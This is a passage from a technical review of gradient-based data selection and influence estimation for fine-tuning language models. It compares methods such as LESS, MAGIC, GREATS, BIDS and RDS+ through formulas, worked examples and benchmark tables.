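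Accounting for later training steps can improve the estimate a little even when the future batches are unknown, as they are when someone selects data before the final run. Liu and Li tested this by repeating the image experiments with 32 random continuations. The ranking from one continuation typically had a correlation of about 0.86 with the average ranking, so the later effect depended mostly on the change itself. An estimate that assumed the current curvature would stay constant reached correlations of 0.73 and 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.62 for the exact one-step effect.

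They also tested their full estimate on language models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Over eight steps, the median correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across model sizes, and the estimate had the correct sign for the largest effect in 65 of 72 cases. Each correlation covered only eight changes, so the differences between sizes mean little.

### Exact derivatives through the whole run

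A different approach is to compute the derivative of the final loss exactly, without approximating the Hessian or leaving out parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in the original run. The prediction for a run with different weights is

$$\hat L(w) = L(\mathbf 1) + \sum_i (w_i-1)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Setting $w_i$ to 0 removes the example from every step that used it, while the initial parameters and the order of the data stay fixed. The method finds the derivatives by working backward through the run from the gradient of the final loss. At each step, it calculates how the loss depends on the weights of the examples in that batch and on the parameters and moments before the step. The algorithm comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) and recomputes earlier states as needed, so it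 doesn't have to store the whole run.

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on the four datasets in the LESS pool. They removed random sets of 1% of the examples, retrained with the same data order, and measured the loss on 32 MMLU questions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses averaged 0.97. Predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were no better than random guessing. However, TRAK is designed to predict the average result over many runs, and this test used only one. Ilyas and Engstrom did not test TracIn or LESS.

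The peak learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁴, about 67 times the highest nominal rate in the Llama test, so a high rate alone doesn't make linear predictions fail. One likely reason for the difference is that the method needs smooth training, in which small changes to the weights have nearly proportional effects. Ilyas and Engstrom added 10⁻⁶ under the square root in Adam's denominator, which keeps it at or above 0.001. If gradient entries in a model with millions of LoRA parameters are usually much smaller than that, the modified optimizer behaves more like SGD with momentum. The two tests also measure different things, since removing 1% of this pool takes out about 2,700 examples, whereas Deng and colleagues removed one example from one step.

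MAGIC's accuracy also declines as more data is removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom tested removals of up to 20%. Selecting 5% of a pool removes 95%, which is far outside this range. Another obstacle is that each validation loss requires three to five times as much computation as training the model. A developer could average a whole validation set into one loss, but scoring MMLU's 57 subjects separately, as LESS does, would take as much computation as 171 to 285 training runs. The training run must also include all the candidates.

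The method can also break down over long runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied it to models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In the smaller model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% per step multiplies the derivative by about 10⁵³, and almost 45% of the scores were no longer finite. Limiting the size of the derivative kept the scores finite, but the resulting predictions correlated with retraining results at only 0.17 and 0.22, which is close to chance for the 12 sets tested.

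The method worked well over short stretches. Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, and the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size.

### Direct tests of one-step scores

In the closest direct test of a TracIn-style score, from the same experiments, Lee and colleagues used the inner product of gradients at a single checkpoint to predict the effects of removing data. The predictions had close to zero correlation with the measured changes in loss, while MAGIC's correlations were 0.57 to 0.99 on the same sets. Garima and colleagues found a much higher correlation, but for the effect of whole batches on the next step. The near-zero result doesn't settle how well LESS works, because the inner product used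 only one checkpoint and had no Adam correction. The models were also trained from scratch, and gradients probably change faster in that setting than in fine-tuning.

The available tests of LESS itself measure the effects of groups of examples. Nayak and colleagues sorted candidates into ten groups by their LESS similarity to the validation examples, took 500 from each, and trained Llama-2-7B separately on each set. Validation loss rose steadily as similarity fell, and the most similar group had the lowest loss on all five tasks. Groups based on text embeddings or the model's internal activations showed no consistent pattern. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues on several models, the rank correlation between the order of the groups and their loss averaged 0.887 for LESS and 0.058 for a method based on activations.

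Scores for individual examples can be poor despite these high correlations, because errors average out over 500 examples. Suppose a score has a correlation of only 0.1 with the true effects of individual examples, and the effects within a group add up. Across ten groups of 500, the correlation between average score and average effect would then be about 0.9. LESS selects thousands of examples at once, so it can lower the validation loss even if it often ranks two examples in the wrong order. None of these experiments measures how accurate its individual scores are.

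A useful score must also carry over from the warm-up run to the final run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the correlations between the resulting rankings were only −0.01 to 0.09. But worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented across runs among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. *f-INE* provides more limited evidence that LESS scores are unstable. Across three random seeds, the scores it proposes varied 64% less than LESS scores, relative to their average size.

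If fine-tuning scores behave the same way, a high LESS score may be better evidence about the example's type than about the individual example. This would help explain why scores from Llama-2-7B also worked for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured the effects of individual examples directly by fine-tuning the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 on one sentence at a time and recording how the loss changed on others. The effects depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. They were also asymmetric, so training on one sentence could lower the loss on a second more than training on the second lowered the loss on the first. An inner product of raw gradients is always symmetric, so it can't reproduce this asymmetry. The asymmetry could come from large steps or from an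 optimizer other than SGD. Matelsky and colleagues didn't compare their measurements with gradient scores.

### Tests that look for known examples

Measuring changes in loss takes so much computation that many researchers instead check whether a method finds examples that ought to be influential. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported poor results on such tests in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, prompted the models to give harmful answers, and checked whether the example with the highest influence score was harmful.

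For Llama, the inner product of gradients succeeded in 95% of cases when half the examples were harmful, but in only 0.1% when 8% were. With the 8% mixture, DataInf succeeded in 7.3% of cases, and comparing the model's internal activations succeeded in 97.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the low success rates of the influence methods to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the possibility that parameters change without changing the model's behaviour. Approximation errors can't explain the failure of the plain inner product, which doesn't use the Hessian.

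Random guessing would have succeeded about 8% of the time, so the inner product must have systematically scored harmless examples too high. The link between response length and gradient norm is a plausible cause. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which ran a similar test with 250 harmful examples among 5,000, also suggests this cause. The paper reports better results in some settings for a method that, like LESS, uses Adam's momentum and cosine similarity. The paper's own method, which uses gradients of the model's internal activations, was almost perfect.

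The test also assumes which examples matter, so it can count a correct score as a mistake. For instance, a harmless numbered list might really lower the loss on a harmful answer in the same format. Sindlinger and colleagues avoid part of this problem by first confirming that the examples matter. They train small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and check that only the models trained with those sentences learn it. They then test whether influence scores pick out the sentences. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. This result is more favourable than that of Li and colleagues, although it concerns pretraining.

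*DATE-LM* (2025) benchmarks these methods on selecting data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines that don't estimate influence were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on the design of each test, so success at finding harmful or factual examples is weak evidence that a score predicts changes in validation loss.

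## From individual scores to a training set

LESS ranks the candidates by score and trains on the top 5%. But an example's benefit depends on what else the model trains on, so the highest-scoring examples may not form the best training set. If the pool contains two copies of a useful example, both get the same high score, although the second adds little once the model has learned from the first. In *GREATS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to every method that scores examples separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

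### Why two good examples can make a poor pair

Suppose SGD takes one step on examples $i$ and $j$ together, and let $\eta$ already include the division by batch size. With $g_i$ and $g_j$ for their gradients and $H$ for the Hessian of the validation loss, the second-order expansion of the change in validation loss is

$$\underbrace{-\eta\nabla L\cdot g_i+\tfrac12\eta^2 g_i^\top Hg_i}_{i\text{ alone}}\;\underbrace{-\,\eta\nabla L\cdot g_j+\tfrac12\eta^2 g_j^\top Hg_j}_{j\text{ alone}}\;+\underbrace{\eta^2 g_i^\top Hg_j}_{\text{cross term}}$$

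A positive cross term means the pair lowers the loss by less than the sum of the two examples' separate reductions. The term is large when both gradients point the same way along a direction in which the loss curves sharply.

In the two-parameter model, the validation gradient is (2, 1) and the Hessian is diag(4, 1). Candidates A and C have gradients (1, 0.5) and (1.3, 0), a new candidate D has gradient (0, 1.5), and the learning rate is 0.3. A step on A alone lowers the validation loss by 0.559, a step on C alone by 0.476, and a step on D alone by 0.349.

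| Pair | Sum of separate falls | Cross term | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.035 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| A and D | 0.908 | 0.068 | 0.840 |
| C and D | 0.825 | 0 | 0.825 |
| A and a copy of A | 1.118 | 0.383 | 0.735 |

A and C are the two best candidates individually, but they form the worst pair in the table. Both mainly change the first parameter, where the slope flattens quickly, so adding C to A lowers the loss by only another 0.008, less than a second copy of A would. B, with gradient (−1, 1), raises the loss by 0.525 on its own, but adding it to A and C lowers the loss by a further 0.258, because A and C together overshoot the minimum along the first parameter and B moves that parameter back.

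Cross terms shrink with the square of the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.1, A and C would be the best pair of different candidates. But the number of cross terms grows with the square of the number of examples, and a training set of 13,533 examples contains about 92 million pairs. Overlap can matter even when each pair's cross term is negligible.

### Greedy selection in GREATS

GREATS selects data during training. At each step it draws a larger batch than it needs and trains on the part that should lower the validation loss most. There are 10.5 million ways to choose 8 examples out of 32, so the method chooses one at a time. If $S$ is the set chosen so far, the estimated gain from adding example $i$ is

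$$\eta\,\nabla L\cdot g_i-\eta^2 g_i^\top H\sum_{z\in S}g_z$$

The first term is the usual first-order score, and the second subtracts the overlap with the examples already chosen. After each choice, the method updates the scores of the remaining candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

In the example, C has the highest initial gain, at 0.78, just ahead of A at 0.75. Once C is in the set, A's gain falls to 0.282 while D's stays at 0.45. The method therefore picks C and D, which lower the loss by 0.825, close to the best possible 0.840. It misses the best pair because the formula leaves out each candidate's own curvature term, and including that term would have put A first.

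Greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value if adding an example never hurts and each addition is worth less as the set grows. The reduction in validation loss need not have either property. In the example, a second copy of C makes the result worse, and B becomes useful only after A and C are in the set.

Wang and colleagues checked their approximation on different batches after 3,500 steps of training GPT-2. Predicted changes in validation loss correlated better with the actual changes when the prediction included the Hessian term.

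However, the Hessian is too large to use at every step. According to *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026), GREATS in practice replaces it with the identity matrix, which treats the curvature as 1 in every direction. In the example, choosing C would then lower A's gain only to 0.633, so the method would pick A and C, the poor pair.

With the identity matrix, the correction may almost disappear at normal fine-tuning learning rates. Suppose the inner products between candidates' gradients are about as large as their inner products with the validation gradient. At a learning rate of 0.00002, each chosen example then lowers the other scores by about 0.002%. The selection would be nearly the same as taking the top scores, unless the candidates' gradients were much longer than the validation gradient.

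GREATS needs the inner products between all pairs of examples in the batch, but it can compute them without storing any full gradients. For one token, the gradient of a linear layer is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and the loss gradient $u$ at its output. The inner product of the gradients for tokens $i$ and $j$ is therefore $(a_i\cdot a_j)(u_i\cdot u_j)$. Backpropagation already produces $a$ and $u$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, each has 4,096 entries, while the full gradient has 16.8 million.

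### Filtering and weighting a batch

Filter-then-Weight also selects from each incoming batch, but it can give the chosen examples different weights. It looks for weights $w_i$ that make the combined gradient match the validation gradient. Leaving Adam aside, the objective is

$$\min_{w\ge0}\;\Big\|\nabla L-\sum_i w_i g_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Expanding the square produces inner products between candidates, so the objective takes overlap into account.

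The method solves the problem in two stages:

1. Start with the validation gradient as the residual. Choose the candidate with the highest inner product with the residual, subtract its gradient, and repeat until the batch is full.
2. Keep this set fixed and find the non-negative weights that minimize the objective.

In the example, the filter selects C first, leaving a residual of (0.7, 1). A's inner product with the residual is 1.2 and D's is 1.5, so it selects D next. With $\lambda$ at zero, the best weights are 1.54 for C and 0.67 for D, which reproduce the validation gradient exactly.

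Matching the validation gradient exactly doesn't necessarily give the best update. At a learning rate of 0.3, the weighted pair lowers the loss by 0.735, while the same pair without weights lowers it by 0.825. Two copies of A would match the gradient just as well as the weighted pair. In Wang and colleagues' derivation, matching corresponds to the second-order estimate only if the curvature is the same in all directions.

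The filter discounts overlap much more heavily than GREATS does. Without preconditioning, its rule matches that of GREATS with an identity Hessian and a learning rate of 1, which is 50,000 times the rate in LESS. The full method multiplies the validation gradient by the frozen Adam preconditioner before filtering, which also changes the balance between usefulness and overlap.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on instruction data from the same sources as the LESS pool, with a 5% budget. For Llama-3.2-1B, the methods chose 8 of 32 examples at each step. Wang and colleagues adapted LESS to this setting by scoring examples with the current model only. GRAD-MATCH is an older method that recalculates the weights after each new choice. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and F1 on TyDiQA at the end of training.

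| Method | MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU, Qwen3-0.6B | TyDiQA, Llama-3.2-1B | TyDiQA, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.1 | 45.9 | 12.7 | 20.9 |
| Full pool | 28.7 | 46.6 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| LESS | 29.7 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 43.6 |
| GREATS | 29.6 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 42.7 |
| GRAD-MATCH | 28.8 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| Filter-then-Weight | 30.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 44.8 |

Filter-then-Weight beats LESS by 0.3 to 1.8 points. The largest lead, on TyDiQA with Llama, is smaller than the method's standard deviation of 2.7. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so those differences are weak evidence about the quality of the data.

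GREATS does no better than LESS overall. Comparing it with TracIn is a fairer test of its overlap correction, because TracIn here uses the same raw-gradient scores without the correction. At each run's best checkpoint, GREATS leads TracIn by an average of only 0.25 points across the four settings. A lead this small is expected if the identity matrix makes the correction too small to matter.

The ablations, on TyDiQA with Llama, suggest that the filter and the weights both help, but the evidence is weak. With weights, the greedy filter scored 48.7 at the end of training and taking the top-scoring examples gave 45.1, but their best checkpoints were almost equal. The variant without weights scored 46.9, but its means and standard deviations are identical to those of LESS, so the two results may come from the same runs. If so, this variant tests top-score selection rather than the greedy filter.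 Allowing negative weights made training diverge within a few hundred steps, because the solver could combine large opposing gradients that cancelled each other.

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) reports results for GREATS on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on data in which some responses were deliberately corrupted. The scores are averages over MMLU, SciQA, GSM8K and the coding benchmark HumanEval.

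| Corrupted responses | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.2 | 51.1 | 47.4 |
| Random selection | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.7 |
| GREATS | 54.6 | 52.7 | 50.1 |
| Loom | 56.5 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

GREATS beats ordinary training by 0.4 points on clean data and by 2.8 points when 40% of responses are corrupted. When 20% are corrupted, only 9.8% of the examples it selects are corrupted ones. Much of its value here therefore seems to come from avoiding bad data, which doesn't require a correction for overlap. Loom, the paper's own method, compares each example's gradient with those of the rest of its batch and outperforms GREATS.

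### Combining scores for several targets

LESS scores each candidate separately for every subtask. Combining these scores is a separate problem from overlap, because a selection with no duplicates can still neglect part of the task. Suppose the task has two subtasks, X and Y, and the budget allows two of these three candidates.

| Candidate | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.02 |
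| Q | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Averaging the two scores favours P and Q. An average would also give a low score to an example that helps with only one of the 57 MMLU subjects. LESS avoids this by using each candidate's highest score. In this example, LESS still chooses P and Q because scores for X are higher overall. The training set therefore contains nothing chosen for Y.

Round-robin selection cycles through the validation examples, each time taking the remaining candidate with the highest score for the current example, so it would choose P for X and R for Y. This prevents one part of the task from dominating the selection just because its scores are high. But a misleading validation example adds as many candidates to the training set as a good one, even if nothing in the pool resembles it.

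Dai and colleagues found that differences in the scale of influence scores across tasks cause problems when one training set has to serve several tasks. They used LESS to select data from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning and coding examples, for seven benchmarks with equal numbers of validation examples. More of the selected examples had their highest influence score on MMLU, the benchmark with the highest average influence scores, than on any other benchmark. Llama-3-8B trained on the selected 10% of the data scored 64.7 on MMLU, compared with 64.9 for random selection. On BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 3 points lower than random selection.

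Their method, BIDS, begins with the normalization described earlier, which puts all validation examples on the same scale. In the small example, it changes the highest scores of P, Q and R to 0.79, 0.62 and 1.39, so R and P win. BIDS then builds the training set one example at a time. If $A_{ij}$ is candidate $i$'s normalized score for validation example $j$, and $\bar A_j$ is the average score of the examples chosen so far, the next choice is the candidate with the highest value of

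$$\max_j\,(A_{ij}-\bar A_j)$$

This favours candidates that help where the current selection is weak. The table gives the average over the seven benchmarks.

| Budget | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

Much of BIDS's lead over random selection comes from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. With the 10% budget, BIDS beat random selection by 5.6 points on IFEval, which accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1-point difference in the average. With 15%, its average on the other six benchmarks was slightly below that of random selection. After four epochs on the 15% selected by BIDS, the model averaged 47.1, compared with 46.9 after one epoch on the full dataset and 46.7 after four.

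BIDS and round-robin balance the targets, but neither detects duplicates. Once BIDS has chosen 1,000 examples, adding one more barely changes the averages, so an identical copy of the last example chosen scores almost as high as the original did.

Methods based on optimal transport distribute the budget differently. Each validation example starts with an equal amount of probability mass and sends it to candidates, preferably ones with similar gradients. The rule selects the candidates that receive the most mass in total. Nayak and colleagues tested three versions:

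- KNN-Uniform divides each validation example's mass equally among its nearest candidates.
- KNN-KDE gives less mass to candidates that have many close neighbours in the pool, so near-duplicates have to share.
- Unbalanced optimal transport (UOT) minimizes the total transport cost while letting some candidates receive much more mass than others.

With the settings for UOT, a candidate whose cosine with a validation example is 0.1 higher than another's receives about 150 times as much of that example's mass. Every validation example distributes the same total mass, so one with generally high scores has no advantage over the others. Candidates that are close to several validation examples receive mass from all of them.

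Developers can also balance data sources directly with quotas. In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, Su and colleagues reached 65.5% accuracy on 200 test questions with both length and source quotas, and 41.0% with source quotas alone. BIDS-style normalization reached 61.5% without a fixed quota.

Source labels aren't essential for this. Su and colleagues grouped the stored gradients into eight clusters, which separated the maths problems from the Dolly examples with 99.8% purity. Selecting from each cluster in proportion to its size gave 57.9% accuracy on the full GSM8K test, but random selection reached 52.9% with that sample of the pool.

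### Comparing selection rules

Published methods usually change the scores and the selection rule together, so it's hard to tell which one matters. Nayak and colleagues kept the LESS gradient features fixed and changed only the selection rule. They used the same model, pool and budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples as in their tests of small scorers. The pool is a version of the Tulu V2 instruction collection, and the five tasks are BIG-Bench Hard, coding, GSM8K, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

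Round-robin tended to give the best task performance with small budgets, while UOT and KNN-KDE did better with large ones. The maximum rule from LESS was consistently weaker on three of the five tasks. It also had the highest validation loss on three tasks, while UOT had the lowest on three. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the maximum rule chooses candidates close to only some of the validation examples.

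The change with budget is plausible because round-robin has to go much further down each validation example's list when the budget is large. For BIG-Bench Hard, which has 81 validation examples in this experiment, it takes about six candidates per validation example with a budget of 500 and about 123 with a budget of 10,000. Transport methods can instead fill more of a large budget with candidates that suit several validation examples.

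The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LESS. Nayak and colleagues scored candidates against each validation example separately, whereas the original method first averages the gradients within each subtask. When the score is a maximum over 81 individual gradients, a candidate is more likely to score highly because it happens to match one noisy example.

Some of the results held for other models. Round-robin was also best on BIG-Bench Hard with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and UOT was often best on MMLU-Pro with Olmo-3-7B at larger budgets. But with a second pool of 200,000 examples from the newer Dolci Instruct collection, no rule was consistently better across tasks, models or budgets. A developer therefore can't choose a rule from the budget alone.

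To explain why random selection does well at larger budgets, Nayak and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the selection closest to the validation set can gain over a random one. The part of the bound that depends most on the budget $B$ shrinks as $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the features. LESS features have 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples shrinks this part by only 0.04%. The bound could explain the much faster convergence in the experiments only if the gradients vary along far fewer than 8,192 directions. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which language models don't have.

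### Scoring again during training

Rescoring examples during training can reduce redundancy without an explicit correction. Once the model has learned from an example, the part of the validation gradient that the example addressed should shrink, so copies of it should score lower. Scoring once before training doesn't have this effect, and it relies on gradients that become outdated. In one run by Su and colleagues, candidate gradients 240 steps old identified only 69% of the current top 1,000 examples.

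Deng and colleagues describe selection before and during training as two ends of one scale. Their score estimates how much using an example now would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later:

$$s_t^{(K)}(z)=\nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot\dot\theta_{t+K+1}(z)$$

Here $\dot\theta_{t+K+1}(z)$ is the AdamW-influence estimate of the example's effect on the parameters after $K$ further steps. Setting $K=0$ gives an ordinary one-step score. When $K$ equals the number of remaining steps, the score covers the whole run. Deng and colleagues approximate this case by scoring examples on a completed run and then retraining.

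A larger $K$ includes more of the example's later effect, such as the part that Adam's momentum delays, but each additional step adds linearization error. Deng and colleagues tested this trade-off by training a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They selected 32 of 64 images at each step and compared $K$ values of 2, 5, 10 and 25. The best value was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

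Lower learning rates allow a longer horizon because each step adds less error, and effects also take longer to develop and fade. In the two-parameter model, one step at a rate of 0.1 shrinks a change in the first parameter by 40%, while at 0.01 the same reduction takes about 12 steps. The best horizon at the lowest rate may be longer than 25, since that was the largest value tested. The smallest horizon tested was 2, so this experiment doesn't show whether looking ahead is better than a one-step score.

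Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 1% of the Tulu 3 instruction dataset, using 16 TyDiQA examples for validation. At each step they kept 50% or 80% of eight candidates, with $K=2$ for selection during training. The table shows perplexity on the TyDiQA test set. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Selection method | Full fine-tuning, 50% | Full fine-tuning, 80% | LoRA, 50% | LoRA, 80% |
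|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, before training | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, during training | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, before training | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, during training | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

AdamW-influence during training had the lowest perplexity in every column, but it clearly beat the same method before training only when half the candidates were kept. At 80%, the differences were smaller than the standard deviations. The optimizer correction and the timing both seem to matter, but their relative importance varies. AdamW-influence before training beat SGD-influence during training with full fine-tuning, but the order was reversed with LoRA at 50%. The table has no random-selection baseline, so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improves on choosing examples at random.

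Selection during training also computes gradients for candidates it then discards, and the scores apply only to the current run. This reduces the practical benefit even when the method works. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, GREATS matched the final average of ordinary training in 88% of the steps, but selection added 8.6% to the computing time, so the run still took 96% as long as ordinary training.

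## Benchmark results from training on high-scoring examples

Developers select data to get more correct answers from a model, so the most important test is to train on the selected examples and measure performance on held-out questions. LESS did well on this test in its original paper. In some later comparisons, all of which used other data pools, tasks and models, methods that need much less computation did as well as LESS or better.

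### The original results

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the 5% of the pool that LESS selected for each benchmark. They compared the results with those from training on a random 5% and on the full pool, using three random seeds for each kind of selection. The table also shows the scores before fine-tuning.

| Model | Benchmark | Untuned | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
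| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| | TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| | TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| | TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

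LESS beat random selection in all nine cases. The paper reports a gain of 2 to 5 points, but the gains in its table range from 0.6 to 3.7. The smallest gain, for Llama-2-13B on MMLU, is within the variation between seeds.

LESS scored higher than training on the full pool in five of the nine cases, including all three with Mistral-7B, where it led by an average of 2.3 points. For the two Llama models, the averages over the three benchmarks were nearly equal, at 49.3 for LESS and 49.6 for the full pool with the 7B model, and 53.1 and 53.2 with the 13B model. The final training run with LESS took a twentieth as many steps. Xia and colleagues suggest that the full pool contains examples that are irrelevant or harmful to a particular task.

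On MMLU, the two stronger models did best with no fine-tuning. Random selection lowered Mistral-7B's score by 2.4 points, while LESS lowered it by only 0.6. Xia and colleagues suggest that the pool may have contained little that would improve these models' MMLU scores, and that a larger pool might help.

Fine-tuning on randomly chosen data produced much of the improvement over the untuned models. On TyDiQA, Mistral-7B gained 10.7 points with LESS and 7.3 points with a random 5% of the data. Random data also accounted for about two-thirds of Llama-2-7B's gain.

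Xia and colleagues also tested three methods that don't use gradients, all on Llama-2-7B. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks candidates by the words they share with the validation examples. DSIR compares short word sequences. RDS (representation-based data selection) compares the model's internal activations at the last token of each text. BM25 averaged 46.7 over the three benchmarks, slightly above random selection at 46.0, while DSIR and RDS averaged 42.5 and 42.8. The researchers concluded that LESS was the only consistently effective method and that this justified the computation it requires.

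### A larger pool and a simpler method

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They collected all 5.8 million examples that the developers of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, had sampled from. About 71% come from one dataset, Open Orca. For each of seven tasks, the researchers selected 10,000 examples, either from this pool or from a sample of 200,000, and trained Llama-2-7B on them for two epochs.

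Their best method was RDS+, a modified version of RDS. It represents a text of $L$ tokens by a weighted average of the activations $h_i$ in the model's last layer:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens get more weight because their activations can draw on more of the text. RDS+ then computes the cosine similarity between each candidate and each validation example, and selects candidates by round-robin. It needs only forward passes, and the researchers estimate that LESS takes about 4.5 times as much computation to score a pool.

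The table gives averages over the seven tasks. GTR and NV-Embed are separate models that turn texts into vectors for comparison. The perplexity methods select examples with the highest or mid-range loss, and IFD measures how much the instruction helps the model predict the response. Neither the perplexity methods nor IFD use the validation set. Balanced random selection takes equal numbers from each data source where possible.

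| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not tested |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Most methods did worse when selecting from the large pool than from the small one, although the large pool contains everything in the small one and a perfect method could not do worse with it. One likely reason is that the 10,000 selected examples are the top 5% of the small pool but only the top 0.17% of the large one. If a score is a poor guide to usefulness, selecting a smaller top fraction mostly finds stranger examples. The highest-perplexity method, for instance, scored almost 4 points lower with the large pool.

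With this model, RDS+ gained 4.1 points from a pool 29 times as large, but 85% of the increase came from GSM8K and AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat. Its MMLU score rose only from 47.0 to 47.5, although Xia and colleagues had hoped more data would help on that benchmark.

Ivison and colleagues could not afford to run LESS on 5.8 million examples, so its comparison with RDS+ depends entirely on the smaller pool. These are the results by task:

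| Task | Random, balanced | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| HumanEval | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |

Almost four-fifths of RDS+'s 2.2-point lead comes from HumanEval, which had only 148 test problems here. Its 12.2-point lead on that benchmark equals 18 problems and has a standard error of up to about 5 points. Without HumanEval, RDS+ leads by about half a point. On the three benchmarks in the original LESS paper, LESS leads by 1.3 points on average because of its large advantage on TyDiQA.

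The scores for LESS and RDS+ also come from single runs, and Ivison and colleagues chose this version of RDS+ after testing several in the same setting, which favours it slightly. The version that uses only the last token still averaged 45.4, above LESS. The result is therefore good evidence that a method without gradients can match LESS on a broad set of tasks, but weaker evidence that it is better.

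Ivison and colleagues also used RDS+ at a much larger scale, choosing one training set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. Llama-2-7B averaged 50.9 after training on this set, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for the mixture that Tülu 2's developers put together by hand. Training on all 5.8 million examples was no better than training on the 326,000.

RDS+ had a smaller advantage with a stronger model and a newer pool. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 939,000 of the 4.8 million examples in the Tülu 3 pool, averaged 76.1 when RDS+ selected the examples and 74.7 with balanced random selection. Training on the official Tülu 3 mixture gave an average of 73.3.

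### Changing only the features

LESS and RDS+ represent examples differently, but published comparisons often change the selection rule as well. Nayak and colleagues varied only the representation, comparing LESS gradients, RDS+ activations and GTR text embeddings with round-robin selection for all three.

In the experiment with ten groups of candidates described earlier, only LESS similarity reliably predicted validation loss. As LESS similarity to the validation set fell, the trained models' performance fell fairly steadily on four of the five tasks. The trends for the other two features were weaker and less consistent.

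But the group LESS ranked highest was not always the best training set. Among the most similar groups for each feature, the one selected by text embeddings gave higher task performance than the one selected by LESS on four of the five tasks, although its validation loss was much higher. LESS was therefore better at ordering the whole pool, but not at finding the 500 examples that helped most with the task.

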